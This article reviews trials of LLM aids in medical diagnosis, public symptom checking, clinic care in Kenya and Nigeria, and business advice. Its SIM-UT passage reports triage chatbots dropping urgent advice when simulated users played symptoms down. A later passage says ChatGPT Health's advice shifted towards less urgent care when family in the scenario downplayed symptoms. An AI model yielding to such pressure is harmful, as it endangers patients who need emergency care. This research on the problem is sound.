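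After adjustment, the right diagnosis was on the list in 74.6% of aided consultations and 62.3% of unaided ones, a gain of 12.3 points (interval 2.7 to 22.6). For the doctor's first choice, the gain was 9.2 points, and the interval included zero. An exploratory comparison found no clear difference between aided doctors and the AI alone, so it gives no evidence that the two together do better than the AI alone. One of the three researchers works for the company that makes the tool.

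The tool also ran unseen during the unaided consultations, so the researchers could check how often doctors made the same mistakes as the tool without seeing its suggestions. When its main suggestion was wrong, unaided doctors gave the same wrong answer 40% of the time, and aided doctors did so 57% of the time. Without the unaided baseline, the tool would have appeared responsible for the whole 57%. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points, with an interval from −2.7 to 36.8, so it could be due to chance.

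When the tool was right, the raw counts show that doctors' agreement with it rose from about 64% unaided to 82% aided, or 18 points. The doctors thus seem to have moved towards the tool by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong. If so, accuracy improved because the tool was right more often than wrong, and the doctors' ability to tell good suggestions from bad contributed little.

The tool appeared to raise scores by 44 points on the hardest quarter of cases and lower them by 8 points on the easiest. The real pattern is probably weaker, because the researchers classed a case as hard if unaided doctors did badly on it in this same study. With only about three unaided attempts per case, some cases will have been classed as hard because those few doctors happened to do badly, and the aided doctors would have done better on them even with a useless tool.

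Medical students have shown the largest gain. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026) tested 68 German students on three cases of joint and immune disease. Students with ChatGPT-4o put the right diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for students with only the usual resources and 71.6% for the model alone. This looks like synergy, but the lead over the model was only six answers out of 102.

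The aided students first answered each case without the model, which helps to separate its effect from differences between the groups. Their reported confidence and calibration imply that they were already right about 46% of the time, compared with 32% for the other group. The gain from the model was therefore closer to 31 points than to the 45-point gap between the groups, and part of it may come from a second look at each case.

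In one of the three cases, however, accuracy fell after the students used ChatGPT. The patient was a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis, and 73.5% of the 34 aided students diagnosed it correctly before using the model. ChatGPT usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, a childhood disease. Afterwards, only 52.9% of the students had the right diagnosis, and the number who chose the childhood disease had risen from one to 13. Two students asked ChatGPT about the age limit for that disease and kept their correct diagnosis.

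Using the model also seems to have weakened the students' resolution, meaning how well their confidence tracked their accuracy. More confident students were more often right before they consulted the model, but the researchers found no such link afterwards. This estimate is very imprecise because each student had only three cases.

### What differed between the trials

| Trial | Task | How people used the model | Comparison | Result |
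|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | Six complete written cases | Freely, with no prompt training | Usual references | +2 points (−4 to 8) |
| Goh and colleagues, treatment | Five cases, revealed in stages | Freely, with basic instruction and live technical help | Usual references | +6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2) |
| Qazi and colleagues | Diagnosis, some advice wrong | Voluntarily, after AI training | Same kind of aid without the errors | Worse diagnoses |
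| Cusacovich and colleagues | Spoken consultations with simulated patients | Suggestions appeared automatically | No references at all | +12.3 points (2.7 to 22.6) |
| Roemer and colleagues | Three specialist cases, for students | Set prompt with the full case, after a first answer | Usual references | +45 points (about 31 over their own first answers) |

The trials differ in too many ways to attribute their results to a single cause. The comparison group probably explains part of the Madrid result, because the unaided doctors could not look anything up. Cusacovich and colleagues accept that ordinary references might have narrowed the gap. The German students had the most to learn and faced diseases that their courses had barely covered. They also had to paste in the whole case with a prompt written by the researchers, and repeat the step if they left something out, so poor prompting is unlikely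 to have held them back.

*From Tool to Teammate* followed up the first trial's puzzling result by testing a version of GPT-4 set up for collaborative diagnosis. Cusacovich and colleagues cite this trial, and another that trained doctors in AI, among recent work suggesting that doctors gain more when they have a structured way of working with the model. A direct test of this would give every doctor the same cases and model, and vary only the training or the interface.

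### 1,298 members of the public

Most people who ask a chatbot about their health don't know, as a doctor would, which symptoms matter. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how they manage. They recruited 1,298 people in the UK and gave them scenarios to treat as their own, drawn from a set of ten that doctors had written, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants had to name the conditions they might have and choose a course of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group whose members could use any source they normally would, most of whom chose a search engine.

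| | Model alone | People with a model | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | At most 34.5% | 47.0% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | At most 44.2% | Aided people did no better |

The 47.0% comes from the study's preprint, as reported in VentureBeat's *Just add humans*. The article also says the control group was "76% more likely" to identify the right conditions. That figure looks like an odds ratio, and the percentages themselves imply that the control group was about 36% more likely to do so. The published abstract claims only that aided people did no better than the control group on either measure.

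Working alone with the full scenario, all three models were much better at naming the condition than at judging urgency. They named the condition between 90.8% (Command R+) and 99.2% (Llama 3) of the time, according to The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*. GPT-4o, the best at judging urgency, chose the right action 64.7% of the time, and Llama 3 only 48.8%. Even a user who passed on every detail and followed the advice exactly would often have taken the wrong action.

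### Where the information was lost

Given the full scenario, GPT-4o named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time. When participants described the scenario to it in their own words, a relevant condition came up in 65.7% of conversations, a drop of about 29 percentage points. At most 34.5% of participants' final answers included one, a further drop of at least 31 points.

The first loss came largely from incomplete descriptions. One participant with a gallstones scenario told Command R+ about severe stomach pains that lasted up to an hour, could cause vomiting and seemed to follow a takeaway meal, but didn't mention where the pain was or how often it came. The model suggested indigestion, and the participant gave that as the answer. About half of the mistakes seemed to start with what the user typed, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026),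 a reprinted New York Times report. The figure is rough because the researchers studied only about 30 conversations in detail, according to The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients*.

Some errors came from the model as well as from users. Two participants had the same scenario, a bleed around the brain that caused a bad headache, a stiff neck and pain from light. One wrote that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever, and GPT-4o told them to go to an emergency room. The other called it a terrible headache and did not mention how it began, and GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and rest in a dark room. Both messages mentioned the stiff neck and the pain from light, which GPT-4o had named as reasons for concern in its reply to the first participant. A doctor who heard the second description would have asked how the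 headache started before giving advice, which GPT-4o did not do.

The second loss is harder to explain, because the right answer was already on the screen. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation. Participants' final answers contained an average of 1.33, of which about a third were right. If a typical list of two or three suggestions included one right one, choosing at random would do about as well. *Bot-ched advice* (Blackburn, 2025) describes transcripts in which the right diagnosis came up, but the user no longer considered it a real possibility by the end. The models often mixed good and poor suggestions, and someone without medical training has little basis for telling them apart. The Madrid doctors seem to have had the same difficulty, but to a lesser degree.

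### Why the tests did not predict it

Exam-style benchmarks cannot detect either loss. The question writer has, in effect, already interviewed the patient and chosen which facts to include. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this missing stage the "preformulation gap". The test also ends when the model answers, before the second loss can occur.

Bean and colleagues also tested simulated patients by telling a second LLM to play the patient, put the scenario into everyday language, keep its messages short and use no medical knowledge. The simulated patients identified relevant conditions 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people. Their success rate was close to the share of GPT-4o conversations in which a relevant condition came up (65.7%). Perhaps the simulated patients left out about as much information as real people did but rarely dropped a right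 answer once they had seen it.

Simulated users can still reveal faults, even if they are poor evidence that a system is safe. *SIM-UT* (2026) used them to test medical triage chatbots built on ChatGPT, Claude and MedGemma, a medical model. The chatbots recognised emergencies, including suspected meningitis in a child, but dropped their urgent advice when the simulated user played the symptoms down. In a deployment for Kenya, the chatbot kept to its urgent advice in only two of nine such scenarios before the developers changed the prompts and the software around the model, and in all nine afterwards.

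### What newer models might change

All three models in the Bean study are now old, and none was a reasoning model, the kind that works through a problem at length before answering. Participants also used them without the background instructions that commercial chatbots normally have. The 34.5% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how people would do with a current chatbot.

More medical knowledge, however, would not have helped much with naming conditions, because the models already got 95% right when they had the facts. The room for improvement is in the conversation. An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question as the version in the study. That could reduce the first loss considerably, but it would do less for the second unless the model also gives a clear recommendation and explains why the alternatives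 are less likely.

There was more room for improvement in judging urgency, and the evidence on later systems is mixed. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a 2026 evaluation in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, rated more than half of true emergencies as able to wait a day or two. When friends or family in the scenario played down the symptoms, its advice on borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care. Such results depend partly on the test. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) found that the answer format alone, such as a forced choice between letters, could move a model from 0% to 100% correct on a single case. These evaluations tested models without human users, so they cannot show whether the gap Bean and colleagues found has closed.

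The study's other main limitation is that participants read about symptoms they did not have, and better models would not change that. People in real pain might describe it less clearly or notice details that a reader skips, and they have much more reason to question an answer that seems wrong.

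## Clinic trials in Kenya and Nigeria

Trials on written cases can show that an aid improves doctors' answers, but not that patients recover sooner. Researchers in Kenya and Nigeria have tested LLM aids during real clinic visits, where someone has to examine the patient and type up the findings before the model can help. Health workers with about three years of training provide much of the primary care in both countries, often with no doctor nearby, so a good second opinion could make a large difference.

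### How AI Consult works

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma, see most of the patients, and they diagnose and prescribe without a doctor's approval. Penda's first LLM aid waited for them to press a button. In three months of 2024 they did so in only 47% of visits, according to Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*. Penda then rebuilt the tool, AI Consult, to run in the background. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how the new version works:

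1. The officer types into the patient's electronic record as usual. Each time they finish a key field (the complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and click elsewhere, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o. The prompt includes Kenyan guidelines and examples of mistakes that deserve a warning.
2. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.
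3. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell, which the officer can open or ignore. Red appears as a pop-up, which the officer must acknowledge before going on.
4. The officer changes the plan or leaves it alone. After a change, the software checks the record again.

Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the officer had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to change.

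In the NPR report *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (Michigan Public, 2026), clinical officer Vyonne Njeri describes a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. The tool showed a yellow alert about his raised heart rate, with an instruction to check his heart. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri says she would have sent him home without the alert. She finds only about half of the tool's recommendations helpful, but says they are rarely wrong.

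### The study by Penda and OpenAI

Korom and colleagues studied nearly 40,000 visits at 15 of the clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of its clinicians. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The main results come from the last seven weeks:

| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult (95% interval) | Visits needed to avoid one error |
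|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% (22% to 41%) | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 10% (1% to 19%) | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7% to 24%) | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% (7% to 18%) | 14 |

Nearly all the authors worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o. OpenAI also funded the study, took part in the analysis and chose the physicians on the panel. Random assignment and blinded ratings limit how far these interests could have affected the results, but an independent test is still needed.

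Physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Their agreement scored between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Such random disagreement makes a real effect harder to detect but is unlikely to create a false one. A bigger worry is that the aided clinicians wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end of the study. The largest improvement was in history-taking, the category that depends most on how much the clinician writes down.

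The study tested the software combined with training and coaching. In the first month, when clinicians had the tool and some training, treatment errors fell by only 4%, with an interval that included zero. Penda then began coaching the aided clinicians, telling each of them how often they finished a visit with a red alert unresolved and how they ranked against colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from between 35% and 40% to 20% for these clinicians. It stayed at about 40% for the unaided clinicians, whose notes the software checked without showing them the results. Visits with the tool also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

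Patients reported no clear benefit. When Penda phoned them about a week later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be chance. About 60% of patients did not respond to the calls.

### The randomised trial

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) made patients' recovery the main outcome. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with AI Consult (52) or without it (51), and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. "Treatment failure" meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Six Kenyan family physicians, who did not know which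 group each patient was in, decided which events counted as treatment failure. They also rated the notes from 2,000 visits.

The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for building the tool, but had no role in the trial. Two of the 15 authors hold stock options in Penda.

| Outcome | With AI Consult | Without | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
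|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | Rated higher | | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | Rated higher | | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.2% | 2.0% | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Hospitalisation or death | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another. If 70% of the unaided officers' diagnoses were appropriate, a ratio of 1.74 would mean that about 80% of the aided officers' were, which is much less than a 74% increase. For rare events such as treatment failure, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the risks, so 0.77 means roughly 23% fewer failures.

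The notes improved, but the effect on patients is uncertain. Care did not improve on more specific measures either. Among patients with a fever, for instance, 42% in the AI group and 46% in the other group received correct antibiotic treatment, which includes receiving none when none was needed. With only 315 patients, this comparison is too small to rule out a useful gain.

The trial may understate what the tool can do. It began four days after the earlier study ended, in a network with just over 100 clinical officers, so many officers in the new control group had probably used AI Consult that spring and may have remembered some of what they learned from it. The researchers also added no incentives to follow the advice, although the earlier gains had grown after Penda began its coaching.

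### How raw and adjusted figures can disagree

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 in the comparison group, a raw odds ratio of 1.08. After adjustment, the odds ratio favours AI Consult. NPR reported this adjusted result as a "23% decrease in treatment failures", although the AI group had more failures.

The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI Consult and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If some clinics have more failures for reasons unrelated to the tool, such as sicker patients, the group with more patients at those clinics will look worse. An example with invented numbers shows how this can reverse a result:

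| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 45 of 1,500 fail (3.0%) | 20 of 500 fail (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 4 of 500 fail (0.8%) | 15 of 1,500 fail (1.0%) |
| Both clinics together | 49 of 2,000 fail (2.5%) | 35 of 2,000 fail (1.8%) |

The aided group has fewer failures at each clinic but more overall, because three-quarters of its patients attend the clinic where failures are common. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, and comparing patients within each clinic avoids it.

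The trial's statistical model adjusts for clinics in a similar way and also allows for differences between officers. If a few officers in the AI group had unusually many failures, the model would attribute much of the excess to those officers rather than to the tool.

The adjusted figure is the better estimate because the imbalance between clinics is large and unrelated to AI Consult. But it depends on the model's assumptions, and its interval is consistent with no effect. It therefore doesn't establish that the tool reduced failures by 23%, and the raw numbers don't show that the tool did harm.

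### Too few failures to detect a benefit

Only about one patient in 50 had a treatment failure, so even a useful improvement would be hard to detect. Suppose AI Consult really reduces failures from 2.0% to 1.5%. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the number of patients needed in each group is:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.0196+0.0148)}{0.005^2} \approx 10{,}800$$

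That calculation treats every patient as independent. Patients seen by the same officer tend to have similar results because that officer's habits affect them all, so each extra patient adds less information. Agweyu and colleagues assumed that this clustering would multiply the required number of patients by 1.5, to about 16,200 per group, or more than 32,000 in all. The analysis included 9,347, which gave it roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting such an improvement.

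The researchers had planned for a much larger effect, a fall from 2% to 1%. That was ambitious for an advice tool, because many failures have causes that better advice can't remove, such as a patient being unable to afford the medicine. Many common illnesses also clear up whatever the clinician does, as Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

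Hospitalisation and death matter more but are even rarer, affecting about one patient in 300. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations in which a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on these outcomes, and they decided not to extend their own trial.

A large harm is still unlikely, because the plausible range after adjustment runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The central estimate is five fewer per 1,000, or one failure avoided for every 200 patients. At the trial's average cost of 4 cents per patient for the model, that would be $8 per failure avoided, not counting the cost of building and supporting the software. An effect too small for the trial to detect could therefore still be well worth having.

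### What clinicians did with the red alerts

The advice can help only if officers act on it when it is right. The expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts and judged 49% definitely safe and appropriate and another 42% mostly so, about 92% in all. It judged 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 72% of cases.

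This looks like a great deal of underreliance, but the panel could judge only from the record. An officer may have known something that was not in it, or may have followed the part of the advice that mattered. Advice can also be "safe and appropriate" without being useful. For example, a reminder to record a missing temperature can be appropriate and change nothing. Some alerts were annoying. In the survey by Korom and colleagues, one clinician complained of red alerts for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting everything.

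Officers sometimes followed the tool's potentially harmful advice, so they weren't simply distrustful of it. In their safety review of the 2024 version, Agweyu and colleagues examined 1,469 visits and found potentially harmful advice in 115 of them. Officers adopted at least part of that advice in 67 of the 115 (58%), even though they made no changes in response to the tool in 62% of visits overall. Follow-up found no resulting harm to patients. Getting officers to follow more of the tool's advice would help only if they didn't also follow more of its harmful advice.

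### Three ways of scoring the same care plans in Nigeria

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people who read the notes and people who examined the patient would judge an LLM aid the same way. The study covered 660 visits to two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. In each visit, one of 21 community health workers saw the patient and wrote a care plan, then revised it after an LLM commented on it. A physician then independently assessed and treated the patient, so neither version of the plan affected the patient's care.

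This gave the researchers two plans for the same patient by the same worker, one without the aid and one with it. They scored them in three ways:

- The on-site physician who had treated the patient rated both plans, in random order and without labels. (A software fault spoiled the ordering at first, so these ratings cover only the later visits.)
- Laboratory tests showed whether patients with relevant symptoms had malaria, anaemia or a urinary tract infection.
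- Academic physicians, who had more training but had not met the patients, rated the written plans for 59 of them.

The workers liked the aid. They said it helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, and they changed their prescriptions in 54%. The ratings were less consistent:

| Who rated the plans | Patients | Plans with an error before LLM feedback | Change after feedback (95% interval) |
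|---|---|---|---|
| On-site physicians | 450 | 64% | −0.9 points (−4 to +2) |
| On-site physicians, subset | 59 | 93% | −3.6 points (−13 to +6) |
| Academic physicians, same subset | 59 | 63% | −15.8 points (−24 to −7) |

The 59 patients were not typical, because the researchers chose cases in which the on-site physicians had rated the original plan as very harmful or had seen a large difference between the two plans. The intervals for the two sets of ratings also overlap. The disagreement is clearer in the physicians' judgements of which plan would do less harm. Academic physicians preferred the aided plan in 38% of cases and the unaided one in 13%, while on-site physicians preferred the aided plan in 34% and the unaided one in 41%.

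Most of the disagreement seems to have been about patients with high blood pressure. The prompt told the model to give this low priority unless there were signs of a serious heart condition, but the paper's sample feedback begins by urging the worker to recheck and treat a high reading. The academic physicians gave the aided plans more credit for such changes than the on-site physicians did. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the academics may have known more about the long-term risks, or that the on-site physicians, having met the patients, doubted that treatment would work or that it was what the patient needed that day. The ratings alone don't show which group was right.

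Judged against the laboratory tests, which don't depend on either group's opinion, the workers' plans improved little after feedback. The revised plans included fewer malaria tests for people who didn't have malaria, but 42 more tests for anaemia and urinary infections, only two of which found a case. Of 49 patients with anaemia, the original plans would have tested four and the revised plans five.

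The on-site physicians also tested only four of those 49 patients. Examining the patients gave them an advantage, but they could still be wrong, so a plan that moved away from theirs was not always worse.

The workers do not seem to have filtered out much of the model's less useful advice, which helps explain why so many revisions achieved so little. The model made about 3.8 suggestions per patient, and workers followed 34% of them. Of all the suggestions, 53% would have moved the plan closer to the physician's, compared with 58% of those that workers followed. Workers accepted about 37% of the suggestions that would have moved their plan closer to the physician's and 34% of those that would have moved it further away. These figures are approximate because GPT-5 classified the suggestions, using the physician's plan as the standard.

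One limit of the study is that the workers knew their plans would not affect anyone's treatment. In 77% of cases, they also said they would normally have referred the patient to a physician, and they might have used the advice differently in a village clinic without one.

### When better notes don't mean better care

Ratings of notes are process ratings, and they can rise while care stays the same. Suppose an officer checks a child for dehydration, finds none and writes nothing down. A reviewer may count this as a missed examination. If the aid prompts the officer to record the check, the rating goes up, but the child has received the same care. Officers could also copy parts of AI Consult's suggestions into the record.

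Well-organised notes can also be inaccurate. If a health worker misses a symptom, the model and the reviewer both rely on the same incomplete record, and the revised plan may be wrong for the patient even if it fits the record. Abaluck and colleagues tested how much this mattered by replacing the workers' descriptions of patients with the physicians' and running the model again. Its suggestions about laboratory tests improved, but its other suggestions barely changed. It still made more than one suggestion per patient that moved the plan away from the physician's, so incomplete notes explain only part of the problem.

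The risk grows when the aid and the reviewer use the same criteria. Korom and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate the Kenyan visits. Its ratings showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. They suggest the difference may be due to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. Officers had revised their notes to meet one OpenAI model's criteria before another graded them. Penda's coaching may have added to this effect, because an officer can clear some red alerts just by typing in a missing detail.

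But the notes are also part of the care. The prescription in the record largely determines which medicine the patient takes home, so a drop in wrong prescriptions changes treatment too. There was a hint of this in the Kenyan trial, where spending on antibiotics was 15 cents per patient lower in the AI group. That saving was more than the cost of running the model, although the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. A fuller record can also help the next clinician who sees the patient.

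Outcomes can also be misleading. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Some people apparently wanted a drug they didn't need. An aid that leads officers to withhold unnecessary antibiotics could send more patients back to a clinic with symptoms that would have passed anyway, and the trial could count those visits as treatment failures. Two weeks is also far too short to see the benefit of treating high blood pressure, which is fewer strokes and heart attacks years later.

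Detecting an effect on ratings also takes far fewer visits than detecting one on treatment failures, because every visit produces notes to rate but only one in 50 ended in treatment failure. Rating 2,000 records was enough to show a clear improvement in the notes.

A better test could combine the Kenyan and Nigerian designs. Researchers would randomly assign officers to work with or without the aid, then have a second clinician examine a sample of patients from both groups without seeing the notes. If the aid raised the share of correct diagnoses from 70% to 80%, a few hundred patients in each group would probably be enough to detect the difference.

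## Business advice to entrepreneurs, executives and consultants

A model can write a convincing plan for almost any shop or company, so business advice, like clinical notes, may be better written without improving the decision. Three experiments avoid this problem by checking the advice against the later earnings of small businesses, a share price one month later, and the right answer to a business case.

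### An AI adviser for small businesses in Kenya

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, studied 640 business owners across Kenya, whose businesses ranged from poultry farms to fast-food restaurants. The typical owner was 26 and had been in business for a year. The researchers randomly assigned 322 of them to receive a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp. These owners could ask it anything, as often as they liked, and it usually replied with three to five suggestions. Its prompt described Kenyan small businesses, so it would suggest that an owner who needed money try family, friends and informal savings groups instead of venture capital.

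The other 318 owners received a training guide for small businesses. Only one owner in the study later mentioned the guide when describing changes to the business, so this group is close to a control group with no aid.

The experiment ran from May to November 2023. Owners reported their revenue and profit in three surveys before the adviser arrived and four in the two months or so afterwards. The researchers combined these figures into one index, measured in standard deviations (a unit based on how widely results vary between businesses). The journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, has slightly different figures from the 2024 paper, and its percentages are the ones to use:

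| Owners | Effect on the index, 2024 paper (95% interval) | Effect on performance, journal version |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.05 (−0.06 to 0.16) | No clear effect |
| Below the median before the study | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) | Nearly 10% worse |
| Above the median before the study | 0.19 (−0.02 to 0.38) | Perhaps over 15% better |

The more ways a researcher splits a sample, the more likely it is that some group will seem to suffer purely by chance. Otis and colleagues preregistered only three splits, by earlier performance, gender and use of ChatGPT. Only the split by earlier performance showed a clear difference, and according to their appendix, that difference holds after correcting for the three tests (p = 0.03).

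The loss among weaker businesses is better established than the gain among stronger ones, because the interval for the gain includes zero. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East article for managers, reports the 15% gain without mentioning this uncertainty. The owners also reported all the figures themselves, and two months is a short time to judge a business decision. An advertising campaign, for instance, costs money immediately but may bring in customers later.

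### Choosing from the same advice

Owners with the adviser received about 24 suggestions on average, more than most could carry out. Suppose a quarter of the suggestions would raise profit by 10%, a quarter would lower it by 10%, and the rest would do nothing. An owner who picked at random would gain nothing on average. From the same list, an owner who could spot the useful suggestions would raise profit, while one drawn to the harmful ones would lower it.

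Otis and colleagues think something like this happened. They first checked whether weaker owners had asked worse questions or received worse advice, and found no sign of either. Both groups sent a median of about nine messages. The researchers also trained a program to guess from the questions whether an owner was a stronger or weaker performer. It was right 49% of the time, no better than chance, and did no better with the adviser's answers.

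The groups differed in what they said they had changed. Among weaker performers, 39% of the control group mentioned discounts or advertising, and the adviser raised that share by 12 percentage points (interval 1 to 23). Stronger performers with the adviser described more unusual changes. One internet café owner began renting out gaming accessories, and a car-wash owner introduced a new detergent and sold cold drinks to waiting customers.

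This account is plausible, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the results. An early abstract in the Innovation Growth Lab's database of trials instead suggested that weaker performers did worse because they asked for help with harder tasks. The later analysis doesn't support that explanation. It also doesn't show that the discounts caused the losses, because the researchers didn't assign owners to cut prices. Stronger businesses may also have had more cash to try new products, in which case money mattered as well as judgement. A more direct test would randomly give some owners an adviser that warns them about price cuts.

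Two trials registered in 2026 may help show whether the Kenyan pattern holds elsewhere. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) gives half of its entrepreneurs in Kampala an LLM meant to act as a mentor, and tracks business performance. *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed* (Bhattacharya, Roessler and Tibanywana, 2026) tests spoken AI advice in Tanzania and measures outcomes such as borrowing and financial literacy after six months.

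*Mapping AI into Production* (2026) reports an experiment with 515 start-ups. Firms that were given information about how others had reorganised their work around AI found 44% more uses for it. This result provides little evidence about whether a firm should follow a chatbot's advice on prices.

### Executives forecast Nvidia's share price

In *Harvard Business Review* in 2025, José Parra-Moyano, Patrick Reinmoeller and Karl Schmedders reported an experiment with more than 300 managers and executives. According to *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025), each participant looked at a recent share-price chart for Nvidia, the AI chipmaker, and privately forecast the price a month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned participants either to discuss the forecast in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone. Everyone then made a second forecast.

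| | After ChatGPT | After talking to peers |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in forecast | Up $5.11 | Down $2.20 |
| Accuracy compared with first forecast | Worse | Better |
| Forecasts with decimals | More common | Less common |

The change in optimism is the most informative of these results, since it doesn't depend on what Nvidia's shares did next. The result for accuracy does, and it rests on a single share. Suppose both groups began with an average forecast of $140 (an invented figure) and then moved by the amounts in the table:

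| Price a month later | Error of the ChatGPT group's average | Error of the peer group's average |
|---|---|---|
| $130 | $15.11 | $7.80 |
| $150 | $4.89 | $12.20 |

The peer group's average forecast would be closer to the actual price if that price were below about $141.46, and the ChatGPT group's would be closer if it were above. If Nvidia's share price had ended the month higher, the same forecasts could therefore have produced the opposite finding. Even if the sessions took place over several months, the study would have only a few independent outcomes.

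The measure of confidence is also indirect. The researchers treated a forecast with decimals, such as $142.37 instead of $142, as a sign of overconfidence. Decimals may reflect overconfidence, but a participant could also have copied a precise figure from ChatGPT without feeling any surer of it. As in the six-question forecasting experiment, participants gave single numbers, so the study could not measure calibration.

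The experiment also had no group that thought again alone. It compared two kinds of help, and some of the difference may come from the caution people show in front of colleagues. Çelebi reports the study's suggestion that executives consult an AI first and then debate its answer with a team, but no group did both.

One proposed explanation is that ChatGPT extrapolated Nvidia's long rise and led the executives to do the same. Another study supports this. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, gave LLMs past returns and price charts and asked for short-term forecasts. Individual shares tend to reverse their recent movements, but the models' forecasts extrapolated them too strongly. The forecasts were also too optimistic on average, and their confidence intervals were too narrow. *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (Markus' Academy, 2026), a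 summary of a talk by Green, reports that better prompts reduced the bias only modestly. These tests involved no human users, but they make it more likely that the executives' extra optimism came from the model and was not just a quirk of one session.

### A business case built to mislead GPT-4

In the third experiment, the right answer does not depend on the market. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). The "jagged frontier" is the paper's name for the uneven boundary of what AI can do, where two tasks that look equally hard to a person may fall on opposite sides.

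Of the consultants, 373 had to advise a fictional chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most growth potential. They had notes from interviews with company insiders and a spreadsheet of financial data. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed what the numbers meant. The researchers tested and adjusted the case beforehand so that GPT-4 would reach the wrong conclusion if someone simply pasted in the material.

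Some consultants worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to prompt it. Their performance could affect their bonuses, so they had good reason to try hard.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with prompting guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Rating of the written recommendation (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Average time taken | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |

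Across the two AI groups, accuracy fell by 19 percentage points, with wrong answers rising from about 16% to 35%. The guide may have reduced accuracy further, but the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08). If the effect is real, teaching people to get more out of a model can do harm unless it also helps them notice the model's mistakes.

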